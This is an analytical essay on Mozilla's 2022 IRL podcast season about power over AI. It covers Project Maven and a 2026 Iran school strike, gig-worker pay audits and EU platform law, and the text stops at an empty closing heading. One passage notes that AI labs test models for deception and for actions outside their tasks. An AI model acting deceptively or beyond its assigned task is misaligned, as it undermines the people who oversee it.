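# Mozilla's IRL podcast on AI and power: the 2022 season edited by Solana Larsen

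## Who made the season and what it says about power over AI

*IRL: Online Life Is Real Life* is a podcast from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Its sixth season ran from 18 July to 12 September 2022, after a trailer on 5 July, and was entirely about who has power over artificial intelligence and who is trying to shift that power. The host, Bridget Todd, talked to engineers, researchers, lawyers, campaigners and delivery workers over five episodes. The season was one half of the 2022 edition of Mozilla's Internet Health Report, a recurring report on whether the internet serves people well. The other half was a website of data and interviews.

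Solana Larsen edited both halves. In its credits for the report, Mozilla (2022) also lists Todd as host, J. Bob Alotta as executive producer and Stefan Baack as data and research analyst. Pacific Content, a podcast company, managed production and helped with research and writing. Mozilla's Insights team, under Kasia Odrozek, directed the editorial work, according to Mozilla's *About IRL*. Todd was new to the programme, whose hosts since 2017 had been Veronica Belmont and Manoush Zomorodi. Todd already had her own podcast, *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, and described herself as neither an engineer nor an AI expert.

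This was the fifth edition of the report and the first on a single subject. Earlier editions had covered topics ranging from undersea cables to codes of conduct in open-source communities. Mozilla (2022) said the format changed because, after the pandemic had shut people out of public spaces for two years, the team wanted something more intimate than a document. The season was aimed at a fairly narrow audience of people who build AI and people who make or influence policy about it.

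Mozilla's *Season 6* (2022) names 21 guests across the five episodes:

- *The Tech We Won't Build* (18 July): people who refuse or oppose military and surveillance work, among them Laura Nolan, who left Google over the Pentagon's Project Maven.
- *When an Algorithm is Your Boss* (1 August): delivery workers in Quito, Ecuador, and people who want to audit the software that manages gig work.
- *AI from Above* (15 August): maps, satellite images and other location data, and who controls them.
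- *The Truth is Out There* (29 August): groups that track election disinformation and hate speech.
- *The AI Medicine Cabinet* (12 September): skin-disease datasets, a Covid chatbot in Rwanda, diagnostic software in rural India and the privacy of mental health apps.

### The evidence on power

About a week after the first episode, Larsen and Todd were guests on Practical AI, a podcast for people who work with machine learning. In that episode, *AI IRL & Mozilla's Internet Health Report*, Larsen explained that the team used the website to answer who has power over AI, with charts and other people's research, and the podcast to explore what can be done. The evidence for the general claim about power is therefore on the website. One engineer's story on the podcast can show that refusing is possible, but it can't show how common refusal is or whether it works.

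Mozilla (2022) reports that 12 organisations, all elite institutions or technology companies in the United States, Germany or Hong Kong, supplied over half of the datasets that some 26,000 papers used for benchmarking. Benchmark datasets are shared collections of images, sentences or other examples on which researchers score their models to compare methods. The finding comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), and Mozilla's wording of it is slightly wrong.

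The researchers counted how often each institution's datasets were used. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch gave an example: if Stanford had created 20 datasets, the team would credit it with every use of all 20. Of some 400 institutions, about 12 accounted for half or more of all uses. A dataset that appears in a thousand papers counts a thousand times, so those 12 institutions did not necessarily make most of the datasets. Koch said that researchers do create new datasets, but these go unused, partly because a paper gains legitimacy from using one that everybody already recognises. This is still a finding about power, arguably a better one than Mozilla's version, but it suggests a different remedy, because creating more datasets won't help much if nobody adopts them.

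*Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023) covers 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, a larger set than the one Mozilla cites, and divides them among 137 research communities, each working on one task. On average, these communities borrowed their datasets from another task 53% of the time. The team measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if papers use all the available datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The same index, calculated for institutions instead of datasets, had risen above 0.80.

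The stakes are easiest to see in face recognition, where eight datasets made up 72.3% of use. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight. The creators of two popular datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew them because they contained people's faces without consent, but researchers kept using them long afterwards.

Koch himself cautions that the trends were much weaker in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and that the study did not test whether concentration leads to harms such as biased products or illusory progress. So the paper is good evidence that a few institutions have had an outsized say in what AI researchers work on, but it doesn't show how much damage, if any, this did.

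The website's other figures are less well supported. Mozilla says the United States and China are far ahead in private investment in AI, probably based on Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022, which is in its source list. It also says big tech funds nearly half of the most influential machine-learning papers. That figure most likely comes from a 2021 paper by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues on the values in machine-learning research. The Mozilla guests on Practical AI suggested that if large companies pay for the proofs of concept, their incentives influence what everyone else develops. That seems plausible, but a funding share alone can't show it. One would have to compare research that has such funding with research that doesn't.

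A figure about Facebook is closer to power in the everyday sense, because it describes one company's choice. About 90% of Facebook's users live outside the United States, but by Mozilla's account, other countries received 13% of the hours spent labelling and deleting misinformation in 2020.

All of this describes the world of 2021 and early 2022. Koch noted in 2023 that more efficient training methods had opened up model-building to more people, "at least in the short run". Introducing its annual report for 2025/26, Mozilla wrote that the big technology companies are racing to "lock down and control AI", but it also called this a fork in the road, meaning it considers the outcome still open. A US court has begun to treat AI products as part of an older monopoly problem. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, barred the company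 from exclusive distribution deals for six years. His order covers the Gemini AI app as well as search.

### What Larsen argued

Todd recalled on Practical AI that, when the team was working on the scripts, Larsen did not want them to say "AI does this" or "the technology does that", because people program the systems to do it. Todd had been used to thinking of technology as a mystical robot that acted on its own, and came to believe that this way of talking had helped the people in charge by hiding their part in it. Larsen's rule is useful for an editor. Writing "the company set its software to cut her pay" instead of "the algorithm cut her pay" makes clear whom a courier can complain to.

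Larsen also told Practical AI that an air of "dark arts" around AI "really serves the people who use it to exert power", and she compared this mystique to other forms of specialist knowledge that keep ordinary people out. She took a broad view of transparency in an interview with the reporter Ray Fernandez, saying that users should be able to see what the code is doing, what data it collects, what decisions it makes and who benefits (*Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm*, 2022).

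She also told Fernandez that people harmed by a system know something about it that its designer may not. This is her most interesting claim, and it is right within limits. A man arrested because face-recognition software confused him with someone else knows that the software was wrong, and the vendor may never hear of it. But he can't tell from his own case why it went wrong, or whether it does so once in a hundred searches or once in a million. His testimony can start an inquiry, but completing it requires data from many people. Larsen suggested that there should be a way to reach the people responsible, even if it is only a helpline.

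Todd, the host, admitted to ordering from Amazon and Uber Eats while trying not to think too hard about it, and wondered whether users look the other way. Larsen replied firmly that it shouldn't be on the end user to navigate all this, and that responsibility has to be joint. This is why she was interested in regulation, which she called good for business and consumers. Fernandez, the reporter, comments that regulations are only words on paper without enforcement, then quotes Larsen asking for "a critical mass of people calling for change and accountability". Larsen also wanted alternatives to big tech's funding of research.

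In *AI in Real Life* (2022), Mozilla's press release for the season, Solana Larsen said that centralised control over AI "doesn't work to the advantage of the majority of people". In the same release, Mozilla ranked the growing gap between the people AI benefits and the people it harms as the top challenge to the internet's health.

### What Mozilla means by trustworthy AI

In the season, the goal is called trustworthy AI, a term Mozilla adopted from a European Union expert group. Mozilla set out its version in *Creating Trustworthy AI*, a paper by Becca Ricks and Mark Surman dated 15 December 2020 (Mozilla, *Trustworthy AI White Paper*, 2020). The paper defines trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", meaning "tech that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being". Accountability roughly means that someone must explain a system's decisions,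 others can challenge them, and those responsible for harm face consequences. Agency means that people have some control over how a system affects them.

"Considers" is a weak verb because a company could consider accountability and then decide against it. Mozilla seems to have noticed this, because in its later update, *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, the definition requires people to build and deploy the technology in ways that "support" accountability and agency and "advance" well-being. But neither version sets a threshold, so the definition is better for asking questions about a system than for certifying one.

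The 2020 paper was also narrower in scope than the podcast. It dealt with consumer technology, such as social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps and smart home devices, and left military weapons and government surveillance mostly to other organisations. The paper acknowledged that many of its examples came from the European Union and the United States. The season opened with weapons and surveillance, and went to Ecuador, Pakistan, South Africa, India and Rwanda. It can be read as an attempt to fill both gaps, though some episodes therefore apply the definition to cases it wasn't written for.

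### Google's money

Mozilla depends heavily on payments from Google, which pays to have its search engine in Firefox. This makes Mozilla an odd critic of big tech, and events since 2022 have made it look odder. A court found Google to be an illegal monopolist, but Judge Mehta's order lets the payments continue. Federal and state competition authorities asked a federal appeals court to overturn that part of the order. In August 2026 Mozilla told the appeals court that losing the payments could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla, which campaigns against centralised power, was defending its income from Google, though it took no side in the rest of the case.

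Mozilla has a serious answer, which TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026) summarises. Mozilla argues that a ban on payments could drive independent browser developers out of the market, leaving users without a privacy-focused browser and giving large technology companies more power over the internet. It cited its own research, which suggests that switching Firefox from Google to Microsoft's Bing would sharply reduce its revenue. Mehta had also found that a ban would have major consequences for the companies that receive the money. The money also does some good, because the Mozilla Foundation owns the businesses, which Mozilla says generate funds for the Foundation's non-profit work.

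The content of the report also does not look as though Google controlled what Mozilla could say. The first guest in the first episode is an engineer who left Google in protest. On the website, Mozilla reports its own study of YouTube, which Google owns. In that study, YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers regretted watching. Mozilla did choose Amazon rather than Google for a closer look at how AI makes money, but that may be because Amazon was the highest-earning tech company of 2021.

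One form of the objection still holds, and it rests on a premise from Mozilla itself. If big tech's money can steer university research by influencing what gets studied, without anyone falsifying a result, then Google's money could do the same to a non-profit that depends on it. Readers can check the dataset figures against Koch's paper, whoever paid for the website, but have no way to check which stories the team never considered. The funding is therefore a poor reason to reject the season's evidence, though readers have fair reason to look elsewhere for an account of Google in particular. The funding also bears on Larsen's call for technology ecosystems beyond big tech and venture capital, because in 2026 Mozilla was telling judges that its browser might not survive without big tech's money.

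### The futures that Larsen set aside

The host of Practical AI asked whether "Terminator" scenarios distract the public from what AI is already doing. Larsen agreed that they were the wrong picture. She said the team had in mind something "not like SciFi future really" but closer to real life, in which AI affects people as they walk down the street and even people who aren't on the internet at all. The season therefore spends little time on loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who made it, and the killer robots in the trailer are weapons that people want to build.

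This was a defensible choice for five half-hour episodes in 2022, because wrongful arrests and bad diagnoses had victims whom Todd's team could call. It is harder to defend now that leading AI laboratories report testing their models for deception and for actions outside their assigned tasks. Those tests are for behaviour that nobody at the company asked for, and it is not obvious how to describe such behaviour under Larsen's rule of grammar.

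Her best reply would be that the rule still holds, because somebody decided to train the system, somebody decided to release it, and somebody connected it to a bank account or a power station. Saying "the AI went rogue" would excuse all of them and bring back the mystique she complained about. This seems right about who is to blame.

The season is less convincing about prevention, because people can be answerable for a system without being able to steer it. Larsen wants users to know what the code is doing, which assumes that someone at the company knows. But Fernandez mentions in passing that people can't understand how some "black box" models reach their results. Her trust in the knowledge of those who suffer harm also works only when the harm is visible and there is time to correct the system afterwards. If a failure were severe and irreversible, people would learn from it too late. This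 doesn't undermine what the season claims about wages, maps or medical data, but its account of power is incomplete, because it covers the power people have over one another through AI and assumes they can control the AI itself.

### Reception and later seasons

According to Mozilla, the season won a 2023 Webby Award for top tech podcast, a silver Shorty Impact Award with an audience honour, and a silver Anthem Award for podcasts about responsible technology. These prizes are given for good programmes and are weak evidence that the season's argument is correct. Fernandez and Practical AI gave the season friendly coverage and mostly let Larsen and Todd explain themselves, so neither asked them about Google's money.

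Todd and Larsen returned for a seventh season, which Mozilla's *Solana Larsen* profile dates to 10 October 2023. It again featured people who put others before profit in AI. Larsen had by then widened her criticism. Practical AI's *AI trailblazers putting people first* quotes her as saying that control of the internet seemed to have gone to "Big Tech, Big Data — and now Big AI".

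## Refusing to build surveillance and weapons systems

Mozilla's *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), the season's first episode, covers the simplest remedy, which is refusing to do the work. In it, the Belgian engineering professor Yves Moreau says that tech people have a "quite amazing superpower": they can walk out and look for another job. The obvious worry is that the employer will replace them. In 2022 it was too early to say much about whether this would happen, but the episode's main example now has a long enough history to check.

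### Laura Nolan and Project Maven

In 2017 Laura Nolan was a technical lead on a data infrastructure team in Google's Dublin office. On one of her regular trips to San Francisco, a senior colleague told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to be involved. Google was going to build "air gap" data centres, whose machines have no connection to outside networks. This would be complex and expensive, so Nolan asked why Google was doing it. He said it was for Project Maven, which she had never heard of.

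Maven was a Pentagon project to identify people and objects faster in aerial surveillance footage, including video from military drones. Contractors trained image-recognition models on large amounts of this footage, and the military then ran the models on live video to pick out possible targets. The project also aimed to combine drone video with radar, satellite images and text, so that analysts could follow a target and study someone's daily routine. Nolan recalled plans for a screen where an analyst could click on a house and see a timeline of everyone its residents had dealt with.

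When Nolan raised this with colleagues, some didn't believe her. Others said Google should offer a neutral computing platform and let customers do what they liked with it. The leadership mostly talked about supporting American troops. The neutrality argument seems weak here, because Google was supplying the image recognition and planning special data centres for the project. Nolan described the work as running surveillance systems "geared towards finding people to kill", and decided she could not be involved in any way.

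About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to pledge never to build warfare technology. Nolan resigned in 2018, and Google, by then under public pressure, pulled out of Maven the same year. The mass protest drew heavy press coverage, though the episode focuses mostly on Nolan. Her resignation alone would probably not have made Google withdraw.

### Maven after Google

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took Google's place. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) traces what followed, drawing partly on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. According to Manson, the military had already introduced Maven's models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, so the protest came too late to keep the software out of combat.

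The US military continued to use Maven after Google left the project. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work in the vehicle. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

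Shabibi also examined strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that the new software reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This doesn't show that the software caused the rise, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, and the campaign could have changed in other ways at the same time.

Maven has since become a permanent part of the American military. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

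### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. One was a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press accounts of the cause have shifted over time:

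- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that this was probably a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed the same way. Satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
- An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which relied on the Los Angeles Times. The note never reached commanders.
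- In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises these findings under a headline that is stronger than they are, since AI was one cause among several.

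Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that AI does not pick the targets. He also said in the interview that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

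Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike. The new one takes about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may check the targets before or afterwards, so a target may get more scrutiny than this. But the pace suggests that "human error" and "over-reliance on AI" are compatible explanations. Some people left a wrong entry in a database, and others chose a pace at which nobody was likely to notice it. This fits Larsen's view that people decide what AI does, but it doesn't absolve the companies that make and sell software to work at this pace.

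The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect a release before the elections of 3 November, although the report had been all but finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

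### Refusal in 2026

Google itself has returned to military work. The 2018 Maven protest led it to publish AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. These were company policy, which Google was free to change, and in February 2025 it deleted those exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued in a company blog post that democracies should lead in developing AI. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

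Some employees refused again. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside by lobbying the senior scientist Jeff Dean over lunch and proposing a framework that nobody at Google evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't cave, but it then quietly signed. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, and Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October. None of these departures is known to have changed the agreement.

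Refusal by a whole company has been no more effective. Anthropic's Claude models were part of the Maven Smart System when the Iran war began. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. The Pentagon then stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's safeguards for military AI, and labelled it a supply chain risk. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, among others, and that the switch had "no operational impact". He has a commercial reason to say so, because he credits Palantir's growth to customers' ability to swap models. Still, eight companies have signed up for classified work, so one supplier's refusal probably could not have delayed the Pentagon for long.

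Refusal did not stop Maven. It may have delayed the project or made it more expensive, but no public evidence shows by how much. Todd concedes on the podcast that Maven was not the first, last or biggest collaboration of its kind.

There is still a reasonable case for refusing. In 2017 most people at Google did not know about Maven, and the public learned of it because employees objected and some of them talked to reporters. Nolan's interview with The New York Times led the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 180 organisations, to invite her to speak at the United Nations. Nolan never claimed that leaving would end the project. She said she had to follow her own moral compass, which is a reason to refuse no matter who takes over the contract.

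However, the ban sought by the UN campaign would not have covered Maven, because it applies only to weapons that open fire without a human pulling the trigger. In Syria a commander called in the attack on Barakat's vehicle, and Palantir says people still choose the targets. O'Connor quotes a more modest proposal from Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them, and that they should start asking. This is also the best argument for staying in the job, since somebody has to build those features, but it depends on the customer wanting them.

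### Yves Moreau and the journals

Moreau, a professor at KU Leuven who uses AI to help diagnose genetic diseases, asks others to refuse such work. He writes to academic journals about papers on the DNA or faces of persecuted minorities, especially Uyghurs and Tibetans in China, and asks them to investigate the ethics of the research. In Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, the authorities have sent huge numbers of people to camps and use face recognition widely. Moreau says several Chinese suppliers already sell software that labels people in video by ethnicity.

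By July 2022, Moreau had challenged about 60 articles in a dozen journals, and publishers had retracted eight. In February 2024, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers that he had flagged, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, and *PLOS ONE* retracted a study of Tibetans' blood samples at around the same time, bringing the total to at least 27. That is a good result for one professor writing letters, but Moreau told Retraction Watch in 2020 that over 100 papers on the forensic genetics of Tibetan and Muslim minorities had a co-author from the Chinese police.

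He argues on the podcast that ethical review covers too little. Reviewers check whether the people in a study consented and whether the experiment hurt them. But software trained to recognise Uyghur faces works on every Uyghur who walks past a camera, and the volunteers can't consent on behalf of all of them. This seems right to me. A landowner's consent likewise doesn't settle whether a factory may pollute the river downstream.

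Publishers have not accepted that argument. The retractions whose grounds are public were made because of problems with paperwork. *Human Genetics* withdrew a paper over doubts about informed consent, The Intercept (2021) reported, and the 18 papers retracted in 2024 had consent documents that did not match the research. A study with the same use in policing but perfect consent forms would presumably not have been retracted. One publisher saw no merit in boycotting a whole country's research and preferred to judge each paper separately, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. That approach is fair to Chinese geneticists who study disease, and it is compatible with Moreau's method because he also objects to particular papers.

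Retraction also has limited effect on a technology that is already on sale. It discredits a paper, but engineers can still read the method. Koch found that researchers kept using withdrawn face datasets, and a police supplier has even less reason to care about a journal's notice.

### People who can't refuse

Nolan felt lucky that her colleague told her what the data centres were for. Yeshimabeit Milner, the founder of the American non-profit Data for Black Lives, is concerned with systems whose purpose is harder to see. She coined the term "data weapons" for technologies, often using AI, that police and others use to surveil and criminalise Black and brown communities. Her examples include ordinary cameras, devices that imitate phone masts, and software that merges many sources of police data.

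Automatic licence-plate readers show how such a system works. Cameras on road signs, bridges and police cars record passing vehicles. Private companies run many of these cameras and sell the data to police. Public attorneys told Milner's team about a client whose plate triggered a reader. The client ended up in the New York police's "domain awareness system", then in jail, and faced possible deportation. This is a single second-hand account, so it doesn't establish how often plate readers lead to jail or what else the police knew about the client.

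Milner's term classifies tools by how they are used, which makes it hard to refuse to build them. An engineer who improves a plate reader for a toll road may never learn that a police department has bought the data. Many of the algorithms are proprietary, and Milner says her team can't obtain them even with a freedom of information request. She therefore makes naming these systems the first step, which makes sense because people can't refuse to build something if they don't know what it is. Her organisation also builds data tools for housing, education and health care.

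Shmyla Khan speaks for people who are subject to these systems but never had a job building them to resign from. She was research and policy director at the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, which runs a helpline for victims of online harassment. She remembers daily reports of American drone attacks in nearby regions when she was at college. Her first example is a government-backed app with a panic button for women in danger. To get help, a woman has to let the state track her, in a country that restricts women's rights, and Khan objects to making women give up privacy for security. She adds that few women in Pakistan have phones. A woman under attack may gladly share her location, which would justify sending it when she presses the button, but not tracking her the rest of the time.

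Khan also criticises how technology companies consult people like her. She calls the relationship "extractive" because the companies take their expertise and then answer to nobody for what they build. Her warning is useful because consulting excluded people does not oblige a company to act on what they say. Khan can ask why a product needs to exist, but only the company or the government can decide not to build it.

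### Protection for whistleblowers

Todd says in the episode that tech workers can lose a great deal by speaking out, and calls for legal protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some protection. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against staff responsible for handling safety risks who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company.

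The act would have helped Nolan little. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful federal government activity. Nolan worked on infrastructure in Dublin. She objected that a Pentagon contract was wrong, whether or not it was legal, and took her complaint to a newspaper.

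## Holding automated systems to account at work and in health care

Laura Nolan could leave Google and find other work, but few of the people in the season's second episode could afford to do the same. Mozilla's *When an Algorithm Is Your Boss* (2022) starts at a May Day demonstration in Quito, where José Gonzalez, who had delivered for a big international app for three years, said that an algorithm made his life more precarious than any human boss could. The episode's guests want companies to be held accountable for what their software does to people who can't easily leave.

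### Couriers and their app in Quito

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pay, rate and discipline workers. Eduardo Meneses of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, who was working with Quito's couriers, described their routine in an extended interview that Mozilla (2022) published alongside the episode. Couriers have to reserve their working hours, and booking opens at midnight. A minute before, thousands are waiting on their phones to compete for the hours with enough orders to live on. On one major app, a courier who takes more than 50 minutes over a delivery can't work for the next two days. In the narration, Todd describes this as being "even a minute late", presumably meaning a minute over the 50.

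Gonzalez has to satisfy the customer, the dispatcher and the app. If either person thinks he made a mistake, or the app records one, he loses hours or drops to a lower category. A time limit could be reasonable if a courier could explain that the road was closed, but he has nobody to tell. Meneses says the multinational app companies employ publicists and sometimes lawyers in Ecuador, while everyone who makes decisions is abroad. Fees can change within a day, and couriers don't know why. Many are undocumented migrants, who probably hesitate to go to the authorities. Even the helpline Larsen suggested would be an improvement.

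Meneses also says that Ecuador's local apps pay better and offer very different working conditions. He gives no figures, but if he is right, the midnight scramble results from a business decision, and delivery apps can work without it.

### How to audit a secret pay formula

In 2022, Meneses was planning an algorithm audit with a workers' association and researchers at the FLACSO university in Quito. An algorithm audit tests how an automated system behaves. Couriers would install an app to record how far they travelled and what they earned. Customers might install it too, so the team could compare what the company told each side. The episode also includes an example of a completed audit from the United States.

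Shipt, a grocery delivery company that belongs to the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. An order worth $50 therefore earned $8.75 before tips. During 2020 Shipt switched to a secret formula, which it said would better reflect the effort each order took. Many workers thought they were earning less but couldn't prove it. Dana Calacci, then a PhD student at MIT and credited in the season as Dan Calacci, helped them check. The audit, as Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe it, went roughly like this:

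1. Workers took screenshots of their pay history, because Shipt's app had no way to export it. Organisers at first typed the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. Calacci then built a chatbot that accepted screenshots by text message and read the figures automatically.
2. The team pooled the data, which by October 2020 came to 5,684 orders from 201 workers. They removed orders that the software had probably misread, very large orders, and workers with fewer than ten orders. This left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.
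3. For each order, they calculated what the old formula would have paid. One worker, for example, received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55, for which the old formula would have paid $19.07. Because the two amounts differed, the team knew that Shipt had used the new formula, and that the worker had lost $5.07.
4. They averaged these differences for each worker and compared the results with Shipt's public statements.
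5. Organisers used the findings in their campaign against the new formula.

Shipt had said that average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some markets. The data broadly supported this, since the average worker earned $0.57 more per order than under the old formula. But 41% of the workers earned less, and they tended to lose week after week, so many of those who complained were right about their own pay.

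Calacci told the podcast that there was "a significant pay cut for 41% of workers". In the published study, that figure includes everyone whose average pay fell at all. Half of them lost at least 10%, so only about one worker in five took a cut that most people would call significant.

The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Shipt had about 200,000 workers, and organisers recruited participants through online forums and word of mouth. People who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part, so we can infer little about the whole workforce from the 41% figure. The result is fairly reliable for the 140 workers, because the team compared each order with Shipt's published formula rather than with other people's pay.

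The audit couldn't test whether the new formula was fairer. If it paid more for hard orders and less for easy ones, workers who mostly took easy orders would also earn less every week. To check this, the team would have needed mileage and shopping times, which it didn't have. The study shows that many workers took a pay cut that Shipt had not announced, which is a good reason to demand an explanation but doesn't prove that the cut was unfair.

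The non-profit Coworker.org published early results in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), reporting an average loss of 11% among workers whose pay fell. Workers called a three-day stoppage that October and demanded a return to transparent pay. Calacci and Pentland, writing two years later, mention no concession from Shipt.

Calacci also helped to create WeClock, an open-source phone app for workers in any trade. It records data such as location, movement and hours, which workers can export to a union organiser. American unions had piloted it by 2022, and union leaders in the Global South were learning to use it to gather evidence of wage theft.

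Such tools are hard to keep going. Calacci told Mozilla (2022) that the technology is not so complicated, but gig workers are used to polished apps from billion-dollar companies, and few workers or organisers know how to analyse data. No workers' group had adopted the Shipt tool without researchers' help when the study came out. Nearly half of the contributors had sent in all their orders on a single day, so it is unclear whether they found it useful long term. Current AI models could do much of the transcription and analysis, so the lack of technical skill is probably a smaller obstacle now. Organising people, which Calacci also called hard, still takes time and personal relationships. Researchers continue to build these tools, and *FairFare* (2025) presents one that collects rideshare data for labour organisers.

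### European law on automated decisions

Workers can embarrass a company with an audit, but an audit can't force the company to change. Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute in Brussels, therefore wanted workers to have legal rights. She told the podcast that the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, was "product market legislation", which sets conditions for selling AI systems. A system that meets every condition for sale can still suspend a courier by mistake, and the courier then needs a right to know the reason and to get the decision changed.

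Ponce Del Castillo also complained that policymakers focused on transparency and gave little attention to enforcement, fines or the right to contest decisions. The Shipt case supports her, because workers obtained a good deal of transparency through their own efforts and Shipt was still free to ignore them.

She had more hope for the Platform Work Directive, which the Commission proposed in December 2021, and expected it to make platform workers employees. The EU's governments adopted it on 14 October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). The final version is more limited than she expected. A worker is presumed to be an employee if the platform controls the work, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

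The rules on automated decisions are fairly strong. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may decide to suspend or fire someone. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems, although Shmyla Khan's experience suggests that companies can consult people and then do as they like. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them. Platforms must not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

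Under these rules, an app could impose Quito's two-day suspension only if a person had decided on it. How much this helps depends on how carefully that person reviews each case. A manager who approves hundreds of suspensions an hour would follow the wording of the rules but hardly serve their purpose, and the pace of Maven's targeting raises the same doubt about human review. Careful review would be worthwhile because the systems seem to make many mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had cut them off at least once, and nearly half of those workers later turned out to have done nothing wrong.

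Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe in *Employees without Employers* how Germany's upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn. The upper house also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly, since many now work for subcontractors. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their labour laws. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late.

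Some courts and regulators have acted under older laws. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Gonzalez describes something similar in Quito. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, as Simet and Bacciarelli report. The fine is large, but a better test of Ponce Del Castillo's argument is whether Uber treats its drivers differently as a result, and it is too early to know.

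### A global treaty

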